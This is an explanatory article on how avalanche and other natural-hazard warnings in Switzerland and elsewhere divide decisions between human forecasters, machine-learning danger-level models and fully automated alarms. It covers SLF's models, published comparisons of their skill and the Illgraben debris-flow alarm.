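# Human decisions and automated alerts in avalanche and natural hazard warning, and who is responsible for oversight

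## What does a hazard warning system do, and where can a person stand in it?

A hazard warning system uses measurements of a dangerous natural process to warn people early enough for them to get out of the way. Public bodies run such systems for avalanches, floods, earthquakes, tsunamis and wildfires, and on single mountainsides for rockslides and debris flows (surges of mud, water and boulders that run down a stream bed). The United Nations definition covers the instruments and everything else that lets threatened people receive a meaningful warning and act on it in time. *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards* (Sättele, Bründl and Straub, 2016) adopts that definition, under which a system fails if nobody heeds its siren, even when its sensor works perfectly.

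Ten years ago, Swiss avalanche forecasting could still be described as mainly non-automated, but that has begun to change. In winter 2024/25, the WSL Institute for Snow and Avalanche Research SLF, which produces the national avalanche bulletin from Davos, made a machine-learning model of the danger level part of its standard forecasting procedure, according to its *Avalanche Bulletin Interpretation Guide* (2025). People still write and publish the bulletin. The term "automated" is also used for a very different arrangement elsewhere, in which sensors that detect moving debris switch on red lights without a human decision.

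### One warning, step by step

At 17:00 on 16 February 2026, SLF put the avalanche danger in the Goms, a high valley in the canton of Valais, at 4+, the upper end of the second-highest of five levels. At 18:29 the local commune, Gemeinde Obergoms, warned in *Lawinengefahr-Situation Goms* (2026) that very large avalanches could release on their own and reach the valley floor, and said the road between Obergesteln and Niederwald was closed. SLF kept the danger at 4+ the next morning, and at 09:08 the commune added in *Lawinengefahr* (2026) that settlements might also be in danger. By that evening SLF had lowered the danger to 4=, the middle of the level, and the commune announced the first reopenings at 18:13. Gemeinde Obergoms reported that more followed at 08:29 on 18 February, with the danger now at 4-.

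Behind those notices lies a chain of five steps.

A warning system starts with measurement. Sättele and colleagues report that the Swiss network has about 160 automatic snow and weather stations, which record snow height, temperature, humidity, solar radiation and wind. SLF also pays trained observers, many of whom report between 6 and 8 in the morning. Twice a month it sends specialists to dig about 80 snow profiles, because snow layering matters a great deal and is hard to measure with automatic stations.

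A person or a program then has to interpret the data. A physical model called SNOWPACK calculates the snow layers at every station throughout the winter, weather models forecast the next day's snowfall and wind, and the machine-learning model generates a suggested danger level. Forecasters compare these results with the field reports.

The decision to warn is a separate step from interpretation, though the two are easy to confuse. A forecaster who knows that the snowpack is weak must still decide whether to publish danger level 3 or 4. At SLF, a team of nine makes this decision, according to *Achtung, weisse Gefahr* in Südostschweiz. Many services have not written down how this step works. In *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016) call most operational warning systems heuristic, meaning that they lack a formal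 or transparent definition.

Dissemination means getting the decision to the people who need it. SLF publishes its avalanche bulletin at 5 pm. In winter, it publishes again at 8 am if it has forecast danger level 3 or higher anywhere in the country. The bulletin goes out through a website, an app, radio and television.

The last step is protective action, such as closing a road, blasting a slope to release the snow in a controlled way, or evacuating a village. SLF can recommend these measures, but the people responsible for local public safety decide whether to take them.

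A service can automate any one of these steps without automating the others. The weather stations automate only measurement. A push message from the app automates the delivery of a decision that a person made. A barrier that drops across a road by itself automates protective action. Calling a warning "automated" is therefore very vague unless the writer specifies which step is automated.

It also matters for speed. On the first evening in the Goms, the commune's notice came 89 minutes after the bulletin. This interval doesn't measure how long officials took to decide, since they may well have closed the road before they wrote the notice. A model that produced the danger level in a second would not have shortened the interval.

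### Forecasting, warning and alarm systems

Sättele and colleagues sort warning systems into three classes by how much of the warning chain runs without people. The class names have narrower meanings here than in everyday speech.

| | Forecasting system | Warning system | Alarm system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it monitors | Precursors | Precursors | An event already under way |
| What starts the analysis | The clock: experts assess the data at regular intervals | A threshold, which alerts experts | A threshold |
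| What settles the decision | Expert judgement | Expert judgement | The threshold itself |
| Usual response | A published danger level, then local measures | Organised evacuation or closure | Sirens, red lights, barriers, power cuts on railway lines |
| Example | The Swiss avalanche bulletin, up to a day ahead | The Preonzo rockslide in Ticino, days ahead | The Illgraben debris-flow alarm in Valais, 5 to 15 minutes ahead |

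A precursor is a sign that comes before the event, such as heavy rain, a widening crack, or a weak layer under new snow. The class of system a service can build depends largely on whether the hazard has good precursors. Earthquakes have no clear ones, so instruments can only detect the shaking once it has begun. That leaves a lead time of seconds, which is too short for people to discuss the warning. Large river floods build up visibly, so experts have time to look at the data, debate it, and call a colleague upstream.

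A second reason is that early signs are ambiguous. A slope that speeds up may fail tomorrow or slow down again, and predictions improve as the event approaches. Human judgement is therefore most useful early, when there is still time for it, because little uncertainty remains once boulders are passing the sensor.

Avalanches are a good main case partly because they have both fully automatic warning systems and mostly human ones. An avalanche releases suddenly, like a small rockfall, and some railways have automatic alarms on the slopes above them. The lead time from these alarms depends on how far the snow has to travel. It is very short, which is largely why services also run regional forecasts, made mostly by people.

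An alarm system leaves people out because there is no time to involve them, while a forecasting system includes them because interpreting the snowpack has been too hard for a machine. Better models would not add to the seconds available before an earthquake, but they could remove much of the original reason for having a forecaster assign the danger level. It is harder to say whether another reason would remain.

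### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

Three terms describe where the person stands.

- **Human in the loop:** no warning goes out until a person has approved it.
- **Human on the loop:** the system issues warnings by itself while a person watches and can cancel or correct them.
- **Fully automated alert:** the system sends an alert, or triggers a protective measure, with no human decision between detection and release.

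Forecasting and warning systems, as defined above, have a human in the loop, while alarm systems send fully automated alerts. At the Illgraben, the operators receive a message in parallel with the red lights. Receiving a message is not enough to put an operator "on the loop", because oversight requires being able to cancel the alarm and having the time and information to do so before people act on it. An earthquake warning of a few seconds doesn't give anyone that chance.

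In a warning system, the experts "in the loop" check the data only when a reading crosses a threshold. They can stop a false alarm from reaching the public, but if no reading crosses the threshold during a real build-up, nobody may check at all. Designers can respond by setting the threshold low, as they did at Preonzo, and accepting many needless calls to the experts. A forecasting system avoids the problem because its experts assess the data every day, even when no reading is unusual. If a service replaced that daily routine with a model that called a forecaster only for unusual days, it would still have a human in the loop, but it would lose this protection.

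### The five danger levels

European services have used the same avalanche danger scale since 1993. EAWS (2025), the association of European Avalanche Warning Services, defines the danger level by the snowpack's stability, how that stability varies across the area, and how large avalanches can get. The frequencies and shares of deaths below are rounded figures from SLF.

| Level | What to expect | How often forecast | Share of avalanche deaths |
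|---|---|---|---|
| 5, very high | Numerous very large and extremely large natural avalanches, which can reach valley roads and settlements | Very rarely | About 1% |
| 4, high | Natural and often very large avalanches likely; people can easily trigger avalanches on many steep slopes | A few days a winter | About 10% |
| 3, considerable | People can easily trigger avalanches, particularly on steep slopes; some natural avalanches | About 30% of the winter | About 50% |
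| 2, moderate | People can trigger avalanches, in particular on very steep slopes | About 50% | About 30% |
| 1, low | People can trigger avalanches only in isolated cases, in particular on extremely steep slopes | About 20% | About 5% |

The danger levels are numbered categories, so the numbers cannot be added or averaged. Danger rises faster than the numbers do. According to EAWS's *Avalanche Danger Scale*, the danger at level 3 is probably twice that at level 2. Each level applies to a whole region, which by the EAWS description covers at least 100 square kilometres, and does not indicate the danger on any single slope.

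Two groups rely on the bulletin. Backcountry skiers, who travel outside secured runs, use it to choose a route or decide to stay at home. SLF's *Danger levels* reports that when a slab avalanche buries a snow-sports enthusiast, that person or another member of the group released it in more than 90% of cases. The second group is local authorities and safety services, who protect roads, railways and villages, mostly from avalanches that nobody triggered. SLF shifts the bulletin's content towards this second group from danger level 3 upwards, and writes mainly for them at level 5, when hardly anyone can ski.

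These groups can need different information from the same danger level. Forecasters distinguish two kinds of level 4. In a "road high", very large natural avalanches threaten traffic routes. In a "skier high", people can set off medium and large avalanches on almost any steep slope, while the roads stay mostly unaffected. A commune therefore needs more than a model's correct level 4 to decide whether to close a road. *Neue Lawinenskala*, in the Tiroler Tageszeitung, reported that a revision of the scale due in winter 2027/28 will keep the five levels. A draft, the *Proposal of the updated European Avalanche Danger Scale*, adds a separate column of recommendations for public safety authorities.

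The table also shows that levels 2 and 3 account for about four-fifths of the deaths and most of the winter, but decisions about villages and main roads cluster at levels 4 and 5. SLF forecasts level 4 on only 2.1% of winter days. A forecaster or a model can therefore have an excellent record over a whole season, with almost none of it coming from the days when an official may have to order an evacuation.

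### Hits, misses and false alarms

Any yes-or-no warning has four possible outcomes. The counts in this table are invented: 1,000 days, 20 of them with a dangerous event.

| | Dangerous event | No dangerous event |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit: 19 | False alarm: 49 |
| **No warning** | Miss: 1 | Correct silence: 931 |

The *probability of detection* is the chance of a warning when an event occurs:

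hits / (hits + misses) = 19 / 20 = 95%

The *probability of false alarm* is the chance of a warning when no event occurs:

false alarms / (false alarms + correct silences) = 49 / 980 = 5%

Sättele and colleagues use these same values, 95% and 5%, as an example of medium reliability. Yet 49 of the 68 warnings in the table (72%) were false.

Most of the warnings are false because the 5% chance of a false alarm applies to 980 quiet days, while there are only 20 dangerous days to detect. If the event were ten times rarer, with 2 dangerous days in 1,000, the same system would give about 50 false alarms for 2 hits, and some 96% of its warnings would be false. Even with 99% detection and 1% false alarm, the paper's example of high reliability, a third of the warnings would be false with 20 dangerous days. People often call the share of warnings that are false the "false alarm rate". This is different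 from the probability of false alarm, which is the chance of a warning on a quiet day, and the two can differ by a factor of ten or more.

The people who live under the slope experience the share. They don't count the 931 days on which the siren correctly stayed quiet. Sättele and colleagues build this into their measure of effectiveness, the fraction of the original risk that a system removes. For the Illgraben alarm it reduces to a product:

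effectiveness = probability of detection × probability that people comply

Compliance is assumed to start at 95% and fall as false alarms accumulate. With 95% detection and 95% compliance, a system removes about 90% of the risk. If repeated false alarms cut compliance to half, it removes less than 48%, even if the sensors work as well as before. I trust the general relationship more than the numbers, because the starting value comes from traffic studies of people at red lights and the decline comes from an experiment with students, rather than from residents of an Alpine valley.

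Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Lowering it may eliminate the single miss, but would also produce more false alarms and could exhaust much of the public's patience. A person who reviews alerts before the siren sounds could reject many of the 49 false alarms, but could also reject some of the 19 hits or approve them too late. Even a fully automated alert depends on a human choice, because someone picked the threshold, perhaps years before the storm. Every service that automates a step therefore has to settle who or what should decide to issue a warning, and who is responsible when a warning is wrong, late or missing.

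## How do machine forecasts of avalanche danger compare with human ones?

On most winter days in Switzerland, the best models now distinguish safer conditions from more dangerous ones almost as well as the forecasters in Davos do. There is much less evidence about their performance on the few days each winter when a commune may have to close a road or evacuate a village.

### From weather station to model output

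Techel, Purves and colleagues (2025), in *Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?*, describe a forecasting system that uses measurements from 147 automatic weather stations, 142 of them in the Alps. Most stand at the elevations where avalanches start. The snowpack model SNOWPACK uses their measurements to simulate the snow at each station on flat ground and on four imaginary 38-degree slopes facing north, east, south and west. To forecast up to 27 hours ahead, it starts from its latest simulated snowpack and uses the national weather forecast in place of measurements.

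The SNOWPACK model produces a huge amount of detail that few people have time to read. Frank Techel, a forecaster at SLF who also studies the models, told Hartl (2025) in *World of Science* that forecasters rarely used SNOWPACK until about five years earlier. Three machine-learning models changed that by reducing its output to a few numbers.

The danger-level model assigns a level from 1 to 4. It is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each sort a case through a series of yes-or-no questions about the weather and the simulated snow. Pérez-Guillén, Techel and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven automated predictions of the avalanche danger level for dry-snow conditions*, trained two versions on more than 20 winters of data. The first was trained on the danger levels that SLF had published, and the second on a smaller set of levels that had later passed a quality check.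 SLF's forecasters picked the second for live use. Pérez-Guillén, Techel and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the performance and explainability of an avalanche danger forecast model*, explain that the first reproduced the forecasters' tendency to err on the cautious side.

The instability model estimates whether a person could trigger a slab. For each simulated layer, it uses six variables describing the layer and the slab above it to calculate the probability that the combination is unstable. It then assigns the highest layer probability to the whole profile. The model was trained on stability tests, in which observers cut out a block of snow on a slope and load it until it slides.

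The natural-avalanche model is the simplest. It gives the probability that at least one dry avalanche of size 2 or larger, on a scale of 1 to 5, will release by itself on slopes like the simulated one. SLF combines three small formulas to calculate this probability. The formulas based on new snow over one day and over three days each count for a quarter, and the one based on the instability model's output counts for half.

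All three models cover only dry snow and produce values at the stations. A statistical method then fills in the space between stations, accounting for elevation and slope direction. The resulting map looks very precise, but Techel told Hartl that it includes no local topography, so a skier or a road crew can't use it to judge a particular slope.

### How the trees' votes become a number

The live version of the danger-level model has 1,000 trees. Strictly speaking, each tree gives a probability for each of the four levels and the model averages them, but it is easier to think of votes. The level with the most votes becomes the predicted danger level. SLF also calculates an expected danger value, where P1 to P4 are the shares of the vote:

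expected danger value = 1 × P1 + 2 × P2 + 3 × P3 + 4 × P4

If 40% of the trees vote for level 3 and 60% for level 4, the predicted level is 4 and the expected danger value is 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.6. If 95% vote for level 4 and the rest for level 3, the predicted level is still 4, but the expected value rises to 3.95. Unlike the predicted level, the expected value reflects how divided the trees were.

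Because the levels are only categories, 3.6 is better read as a position between two descriptions than as 20% more danger than 3.

SLF converts the decimal into finer steps by placing "minus" a third below the whole number, "=" on it, and "plus" a third above. So 3.6 is closest to 3.67, which is 4-. The model cannot forecast level 5, the highest danger level, because it was so rare in the historical data that the developers merged it into level 4 for training. The highest possible value is therefore 4.0, which requires every tree to vote for level 4. Values above about 3.83 round to 4= rather than 4-. If all the other trees vote for level 3, more than 83% must vote for level 4 to pass that threshold.

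In the model's first live winter, its output matched a published 4= in only 0.6% of cases. The model as Pérez-Guillén and colleagues describe it cannot produce a 4+, which SLF published for the Goms on 16 February 2026, so a forecaster has to make that judgement.

### From second opinion to virtual forecaster

SLF introduced the model cautiously. In the winter of 2021/22, according to Ottmer (2022), three forecasters each assessed the danger independently and agreed on a joint version at 3 pm. They looked at the model's assessment only after that. If it differed from theirs, they reviewed their own and sometimes revised it. Techel found the model especially useful for drawing boundaries between regions with different danger levels.

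The model's output was awkward to use directly, though. Forecasters assign danger levels to regions, while the model assigned them to stations. RAvaFcast, a pipeline that came out of a master's thesis, closes this gap. Maissen (2024), in *RAvaFcast*, describes its three stages:

1. The random forest predicts the danger at more than 120 stations.
2. A spatial model spreads these predictions over a grid with cells of one kilometre, and maps how uncertain each value is.
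3. Within each warning region, the program averages the grid values near four elevations (1,200, 1,600, 2,000 and 2,400 metres), converts the averages into danger levels and keeps the highest.

The model produces a forecast in the same form as the official bulletin, with a danger level for every region, without human intervention. It is more accurate where there are more stations. Maissen reports the best agreement with the bulletin in the central Alps, lower agreement in the Pre-Alps and the southern Alps, and particularly poor results in the Jura, where few stations provide training data.

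SLF built on this approach to make what it calls a virtual forecaster. *SAFE* (Winkler, Trachsel and colleagues, 2024) describes it along with the software of the same name, which SLF has used to write its bulletin since the winter of 2023/24. For each region, the virtual forecaster fills in the same items as a human forecaster: the danger level, the finer step, the elevation above which the level applies and the slope directions most affected. In a trial that winter, it came within one step of the published forecast in 88% of cases, while two human forecasters come that close to each other in 95% of cases.

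By February 2025 the model had become part of the bulletin software. Techel told Hartl that the software combines danger levels from two forecasters and the model, and the discussion starts from the combined value. In his example, one forecaster and the model are both at 3+ and the other forecaster is at 4-, so the discussion starts from 3+ and whoever wants level 4 has to explain why.

The model's influence depends on the rule for combining the proposals. Techel said that SLF takes the median, the middle value, so the model can affect the starting point only when the two forecasters disagree. Winkler and colleagues had described a mean with equal weights. If both forecasters propose 4- (3.67) and the model proposes 3= (3.0), the median is 4-. The mean is about 3.45, which rounds to 3+, so the model alone would have lowered the starting point from level 4 to level 3. The median prevents that,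 but it can also discard the model's proposal when the model is right and both forecasters are wrong. Forecasters can depart from the combined value under either rule. They can also exclude the model entirely, for example after rain has reached as high as the stations.

Forecasters now use the model's proposal earlier in the process than they did in 2021/22. Each forecaster still drafts an assessment alone, but the group no longer agrees on a view before taking the model's proposal into account. This probably increases the risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different conclusion.

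Some disagreements between forecasters and the danger-level model are easy to settle. If large avalanches come down this afternoon, forecasters hear about them by phone or app and change what they expect for tomorrow. The model has no input for avalanches that have already fallen, so Techel trusts his own assessment in such a case. Other disagreements are harder to settle, and there were many of them in the first winter of live use.

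### The winter when forecasters worked without the model

The winter of 2020–2021 offers the cleanest comparison available because nobody used the danger-level model to prepare the bulletin. The model ran live on 138 days, but only one member of the warning team looked at its predictions, and only to check that it was working. Pérez-Guillén and colleagues didn't analyse later seasons because every forecaster had access to the model from the next winter on.

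The model gave the same danger level as the bulletin in 70.4% of cases across the slope directions and elevations to which each published level applied. Agreement ranged from 66.3% for flat-ground simulations to 74.0% for south-facing slopes.

Most of the disagreements were by one level, and the model was usually lower than the bulletin. On north-facing slopes, it was one level lower in 20.6% of cases and one level higher in 10.7%. On flat ground, the figures were 28.2% and 4.2%. When the two differed, the published level usually ranked second in the model's output, so few of these cases were large errors. Still, a service that had published the model's output unchanged that winter would have issued lower warnings overall.

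The model did well during snowstorms and often raised its danger estimate several hours before the bulletin did. It did worse where the snowpack contained a persistent weak layer, a fragile layer that forms in older snow and can stay dangerous for weeks after the last storm. The correlation between the model and the bulletin was 0.78 at the Weissfluhjoch station above Davos, where forecasters named this problem on 69% of days, and 0.90 at Vallée de la Sionne in the west, where they named it on 36% of days.

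In February 2021, the model's and the forecasters' danger ratings for Weissfluhjoch diverged widely. The model's expected danger value fell from 3 to 1.5, while the forecasters lowered their rating from 3+ in small steps and only reached level 1 at the end of the month. The model's inputs are one plausible cause. When Pérez-Guillén and colleagues analysed which inputs affected the predictions most, recent snowfall dominated and measures of snowpack stability contributed little. Once it stops snowing, few of the influential inputs would keep such a model's predicted danger high.

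Yet forecasters may also be slow to lower a warning, because they may have to justify the decision if a fatal accident follows, whereas nobody blames them for leaving level 3 in place for two more quiet days. Techel told Hartl that SLF had no solution yet for this case. A mistake here would be serious because SLF expects more deaths when the old snow is weak than with other avalanche problems at the same danger level.

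Some errors came from the weather model rather than the random forest. In mid-March 2021, when the bulletin for Davos rose to level 4, the weather model underestimated the snowfall. Its daily forecasts for three days added up to 40 centimetres, against 59 in the three-day figure that included station measurements. As a result, the danger forecast was too low. The version of the danger-level model that ran on measured weather did better. Human forecasters also rely on the weather forecast, but they can phone the meteorologists about it.

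### Why agreement can't show who was right

The 70% agreement does not measure the model's accuracy, because the bulletin can also be wrong. Suppose a model and a bulletin disagree on 30 of 100 days. The model would be clearly worse if the bulletin was right on all 30 days and clearly better if the model was, but the agreement would be 70% in either case. Both could also have been wrong on some of the 70 days when they agreed.

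No instrument measures avalanche danger, even in hindsight, whereas a rainfall forecast can be checked against a rain gauge the next day. A slope may have been close to failing all day without anyone skiing it. When SLF checks a past danger level, it relies on observers' assessments and the avalanches they saw, so the check depends partly on human judgment.

These opinions differ too. Pérez-Guillén and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the human forecast matched trained observers' assessments on the day itself about 76% of the time. In the same study, the two versions of the model scored between 72% and 78%. Older programs had reached 70% and 73% for the Davos area alone, in one case with the help of the previous day's danger level. Three decades of better computing have barely moved the number, and part of the reason may be that it can't go much higher. If the people who supply the answers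 only agree with each other about three-quarters of the time, a perfect model would also appear to be wrong fairly often. (What has improved is the coverage. An earlier attempt at the whole Swiss Alps managed 52%.)

A model trained on human danger levels gets a better score by copying forecasters' habits, including bad ones. To find out whether the model is better than the forecasters, researchers have to compare both with independent evidence.

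### Counting avalanches instead

Techel and colleagues compared predictions with avalanches from three winters, 2022/23 to 2024/25. They used the predictions that were actually available at 3 pm, when forecasters meet to prepare the next day's bulletin. The comparison covered 2,977 natural avalanches and 1,223 that people had triggered, 386 of which caught at least one person. All the avalanches were dry slabs, and nearly all were of size 2 or larger. The smaller ones had all caught someone.

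A list of avalanches isn't enough for a fair test. If forecasters publish level 2 for half the winter, many avalanches will happen at level 2 simply because level 2 days are so common. Ideally, researchers would also have a list of slopes that did not slide, but nobody reports those. Techel and colleagues therefore picked 709 reference points across the Swiss mountains, mostly at random, at elevations similar to those of the recorded avalanches. They looked up what the bulletin and the models had forecast at each point through the three winters to find how common each forecast was, whether or not anything slid there.

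For each step of the forecast they then calculated:

event ratio = avalanches at that step / reference values at that step

In an invented example, one step has 10 avalanches per 1,000 reference values and the next has 20, so the ratio doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. A forecast with no skill would show the same ratio at every step. The more steeply the ratio rises from step to step, the better the forecast separates dangerous conditions from ordinary ones.

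The bulletin rates danger in steps and the models produce probabilities, so Techel and colleagues grouped the models' predictions to make them comparable. They sorted each model's predictions from lowest to highest and divided the list into groups of the same relative size as the bulletin's steps. In the comparison with the instability model, for instance, 36% of the bulletin's values were level 1, so the lowest 36% of that model's predictions became its first group.

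| Forecast | Median increase in the event ratio per step, natural avalanches | Increase from lowest to highest step |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 2.20 to 2.26 times | 1,206 to 1,274 times |
| Natural-avalanche model | 2.07 times | Between the other two models |
| Danger-level model | 2.0 times | 1,163 times |
| Instability model | 1.63 times | 286 times |

The human figures are ranges because the models had gaps on different days, and the researchers compared each model with the bulletin only on the cases where both existed.

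The forecasters did better than the models, but only slightly better than the top two. The danger-level model covered nearly the same range as the bulletin over the whole scale. The instability model did much worse on natural avalanches, unsurprisingly, since its developers trained it to predict human triggering. For human-triggered avalanches, the increase per step was 1.53 to 1.67 for the forecasters, and 1.46 and 1.48 for the two models tested.

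Techel and colleagues found that human forecasts were better than the models' by a statistically significant margin, except against the natural-avalanche model (p = 0.08). I wouldn't put much weight on these significance tests, because they used 100 resampled versions of the same avalanche data, and drawing more resamples can make almost any difference look significant. The size of the gap is a better guide, and it is small.

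It's also unclear how much skiers' behavior distorts the second comparison. The bulletin's event ratio dropped at level 4, probably because people had read the bulletin and stayed away. When a warning keeps people away, there are fewer events to show that it was correct. The public couldn't see the models' output, so this effect may have put the bulletin at a disadvantage. But the models' predictions were grouped in a way that suited the bulletin, which may have lowered the models' scores.

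### The forecasters had seen the models

Techel and colleagues acknowledge a larger problem with the comparison. Forecasters could consult each of the three models, once it was available, while writing the bulletin, but the models received no information from the forecasters or from the field, such as reports of fresh avalanches, snow test results, or repeated observations of a weak layer.

The study compared forecasters who had the models' output and field reports with models that had no field reports, so it wasn't a direct comparison of people and machines. The forecasters' lead could come from the field reports, from better judgement, or from the models. The forecasters might have done worse than the models if they hadn't seen the models' output. It's equally possible that a model given the day's avalanche reports would have caught up with the forecasters.

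One way to find out would be to apply the event-ratio method to the winter of 2020–2021, when the forecasters worked without the model, though a single winter might contain too few avalanches at the higher danger levels to give a clear answer. Another would be to have some forecasters write their drafts before they see any model output, and to score those drafts separately. SLF's software already stores each forecaster's individual draft, so the second option may need little extra work.

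The comparison is still useful to a service deciding what to do next winter. It shows that removing the forecasters from the Swiss system would have reduced its skill only slightly over the season as a whole. Techel and colleagues conclude that public avalanche forecasting may be reaching the point where it is appropriate to move to mainly machine-generated forecasts, at least in a country with as many stations as Switzerland. I think their test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because of what the test could not include.

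### What the test leaves out

The method measures only whether a model ranks conditions in the right order. Because the researchers matched each model's groups to the bulletin's steps, a model that was always one level too low would have scored as well as one that got the level right. The first live winter suggests that this matters in practice, since the danger-level model was below the bulletin far more often than above it. A service that wanted to publish model output would still have to decide where level 3 ends and level 4 begins, and a mistake there can keep a road open when it should be closed.

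The most dangerous days are too rare to have much influence on a score for the typical step. For the human-triggered avalanches, Techel and colleagues had so few cases above 3+ that they merged the top three steps into one. The danger-level model can't output level 5 and rarely reaches even 4=. Techel and colleagues list rare and unfamiliar conditions among the remaining problems.

Avalanche size is missing too, so a size 2 avalanche counts as much in the event ratio as one that crosses the valley floor. This may be acceptable for a skier, since a small slide can kill. But a commune wants to know whether the snow will reach the road, and neither the instability model nor the natural-avalanche model was trained on avalanche size. The danger-level model was trained on it only indirectly, through human danger levels that took size into account.

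Neither 2025 study covers wet snow. SLF's software treats wet and dry avalanches separately, and in the winter of 2023/24 forecasters assessed the wet ones without an integrated model. That winter also brought a lot of gliding snow, where the whole snowpack slides on the ground. The published comparisons therefore don't show how models and forecasters compare on a spring afternoon with rain at 2,500 metres.

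Avalanche records have gaps because observers can't see much in a storm, and they often report an avalanche some time after it fell. SLF checked the natural-avalanche model against radars that detect avalanches as they happen, and Techel told Hartl that the model reacted slightly late. He suspects that the delay comes from the human reports in its training data. A small delay hardly affects a season's statistics, but it could matter to someone deciding whether to send the last bus up the valley.

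Finally, the study only scored cases in which a model prediction existed. The comparison leaves out December 2023 and January 2024, when the danger-level model produced no forecasts because SLF was rebuilding the system that runs it. A warning service that depended on the model would still have had to publish something every day during those months. Techel and colleagues therefore call for fallback plans, with people as the safeguard when data or computers fail.

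### Who uses these models now

Going into the winter of 2026–2027, Switzerland is the clearest case of a service that has built a machine-learning model into its forecast. The danger-level model proposes a danger level alongside the forecasters, the other two models provide extra information, and people decide the level published in every bulletin.

France has a longer history with snowpack models than with machine learning. Its forecasters have for many years used a chain of programs that calculates the weather, the snow layers and their stability. Techel and colleagues describe the models used in France and Canada as support for working forecasters' decisions. The publications they cite for this date from 2020 for France and 2023 for Canada, so the details may well have changed.

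Tyrol, South Tyrol and Trentino, the Alpine neighbours to the east, are at an earlier stage. In training slides from November 2025, their joint avalanche site, avalanche.report (2025), introduced forecasters to a new dashboard of snowpack simulations. It invited them to explore the dashboard but told them, "Do not fully depend on it yet for decision making".

Norway has no dense network of stations, and field observations from its large, thinly populated mountains are sparse. In *Data-driven prediction of satellite-observed avalanche activity from snowpack simulations*, Grahn, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap with satellite data. Two of them work at the Norwegian Water Resources and Energy Directorate, the state agency responsible for the country's avalanche warnings. The team ran SNOWPACK on weather-model data over a grid of 20-kilometre squares and mapped avalanche debris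 from satellite radar images. They then trained a neural network to predict the next day's avalanche activity from five days of simulated snow.

Grahn and colleagues trained their model on four winters and evaluated it on a fifth. Its predictions followed the satellite record well when averaged over the whole region and six days at a time, with a correlation of 0.80. The correlation fell to 0.55 for single squares. During the most active period, at the end of March 2020, the model predicted only 60% of the activity the satellites recorded. Underprediction at such times would also be a concern in Switzerland. The satellite record has errors of its own. The researchers also used the fifth winter to choose between versions of the model, so the results may overstate its accuracy. They call their work a first experiment, not an operational forecasting system.

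Separate avalanche centres cover different mountain ranges in the United States, so no single centre represents the whole country. In KPCW's *Wasatch Back workshop explores how AI can increase safety in avalanche forecasting* (2026), Chad Brackelsberg of the Utah Avalanche Center said that forecasters go through data from weather stations, field reports and ski resorts themselves for each day's forecast. He hoped that AI might sort some of the data in advance, for example by flagging an unusual east wind overnight. That would automate part of the interpretation but leave forecasters to set the danger level.

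A student thesis from spring 2026, *Predicting Avalanche Danger With Machine Learning in NW Montana*, shows why other American centres can't simply copy the Swiss approach. Its model performed worse on a new winter, which the thesis attributes to too few past seasons of data and to year-to-year differences in how the snowpack develops. SLF had more than 20 winters of station data and danger levels to train on, and a centre that starts collecting today will need decades to match that.

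## Which alerts go out with no human decision, and how do they fail?

The models behind the Swiss avalanche bulletin produce a proposal, which forecasters have an afternoon to challenge. In the same mountains, alarm systems stop traffic before anyone has looked at the data. Earthquake warning systems work in a similar way on a far larger scale. Their false alarms can wake whole cities, so they are much better documented publicly than a traffic light that turns red by mistake in a side valley.

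### The Illgraben debris-flow alarm

In the upper part of the Illgraben catchment, a single geophone measures ground vibrations. Some hundred metres further down, two more geophones do the same, and two radar devices measure the depth of the flow in the stream bed. When the readings cross preset thresholds, the system switches on red lights and audible signals at three alarm stations. People then have 5 to 15 minutes to get away from the channel.

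The sensors vote on whether to raise the alarm. Sättele and colleagues give the rule, which comes to this:

alarm = upper geophone, OR (at least one lower geophone AND at least one radar)

To illustrate the rule, suppose each sensor detects 95% of debris flows and gives a false signal on 1% of quiet days, and that the sensors' errors are independent. The lower group would then detect 99.5% of debris flows and give a false alarm on only 0.04% of quiet days, because a geophone and a radar would have to give false signals together. Adding the upper geophone would raise detection to more than 99.9%, but it would also raise the false alarm rate to just over 1% of quiet days. Nearly all the false alarms would come from that geophone, since no other sensor has to confirm its signal. However, it can detect a flow earlier and still works if the lower group fails.

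The real sensors vary in quality. Sättele, Bründl and Straub (2015), in *Reliability and effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards*, modelled the alarm as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that runs from the debris flow to the red light. They used data from 44 past events to estimate the chance that each sensor's reading would cross its threshold. Most components were available about 99.95% of the time, or four to five hours of downtime a year.

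The thresholds and the positions of the sensors mattered much more than broken parts, because other sensors could take over when a part failed. A spare geophone can replace a broken one, but two geophones in a bad spot will tend to miss the same debris flows. A service that wants fewer failures may therefore gain more from moving a sensor or reviewing past events than from buying better hardware.

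### Radar that closes a road

An avalanche leaves less time for a warning than a debris flow. *Reliable alerting*, a page by the supplier Geopraevent, describes a radar that detects an avalanche and closes the road below with traffic lights and barriers, and a debris-flow alarm that turns on red lights along an exposed section of the Rhaetian Railway. These local signals work over a cable or radio link without the company's data servers, so the road should still close if the data centre fails.

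The authorities receive a separate text message. If nobody confirms it, the system tries another channel, such as a phone call, a pager or the community sirens. Authorised users can also operate the lights and barriers through a website. They can correct a wrong closure this way but can hardly prevent one, because the barrier is already down by the time the message arrives. This description comes from the company that sells the system and includes no figures for missed events or false alarms.

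Some services use radar without automating closures. *Artificial intelligence supported extended range Doppler radar* (St Pierre Ostrander, Stitelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-range radar with AI-supported detection that local forecasters at Evolène in Valais use to help them make decisions. The radar supplied observations during a period of heavy avalanche activity in mid-April 2025. The team says detection accuracy could still improve, which is less of a problem when a forecaster reads the output than when the output controls a barrier directly.

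Radar has to point at the slope, while seismometers buried in the valley floor can detect avalanches all around them, in any weather, and cost less. But many other things also shake the ground, which makes avalanches difficult to identify.

### Does AI detect more than 90% of avalanches?

Swissinfo's *Swiss AI model ‘listens’ to the mountain to detect avalanches* reports that a system developed at SLF can now automatically detect more than 90% of avalanches and that AI has greatly reduced false alarms, but it gives no false-alarm rate. The abstracts of the team's three recent publications on the subject don't include the 90% figure, and the numbers they do include are lower or measure other things.

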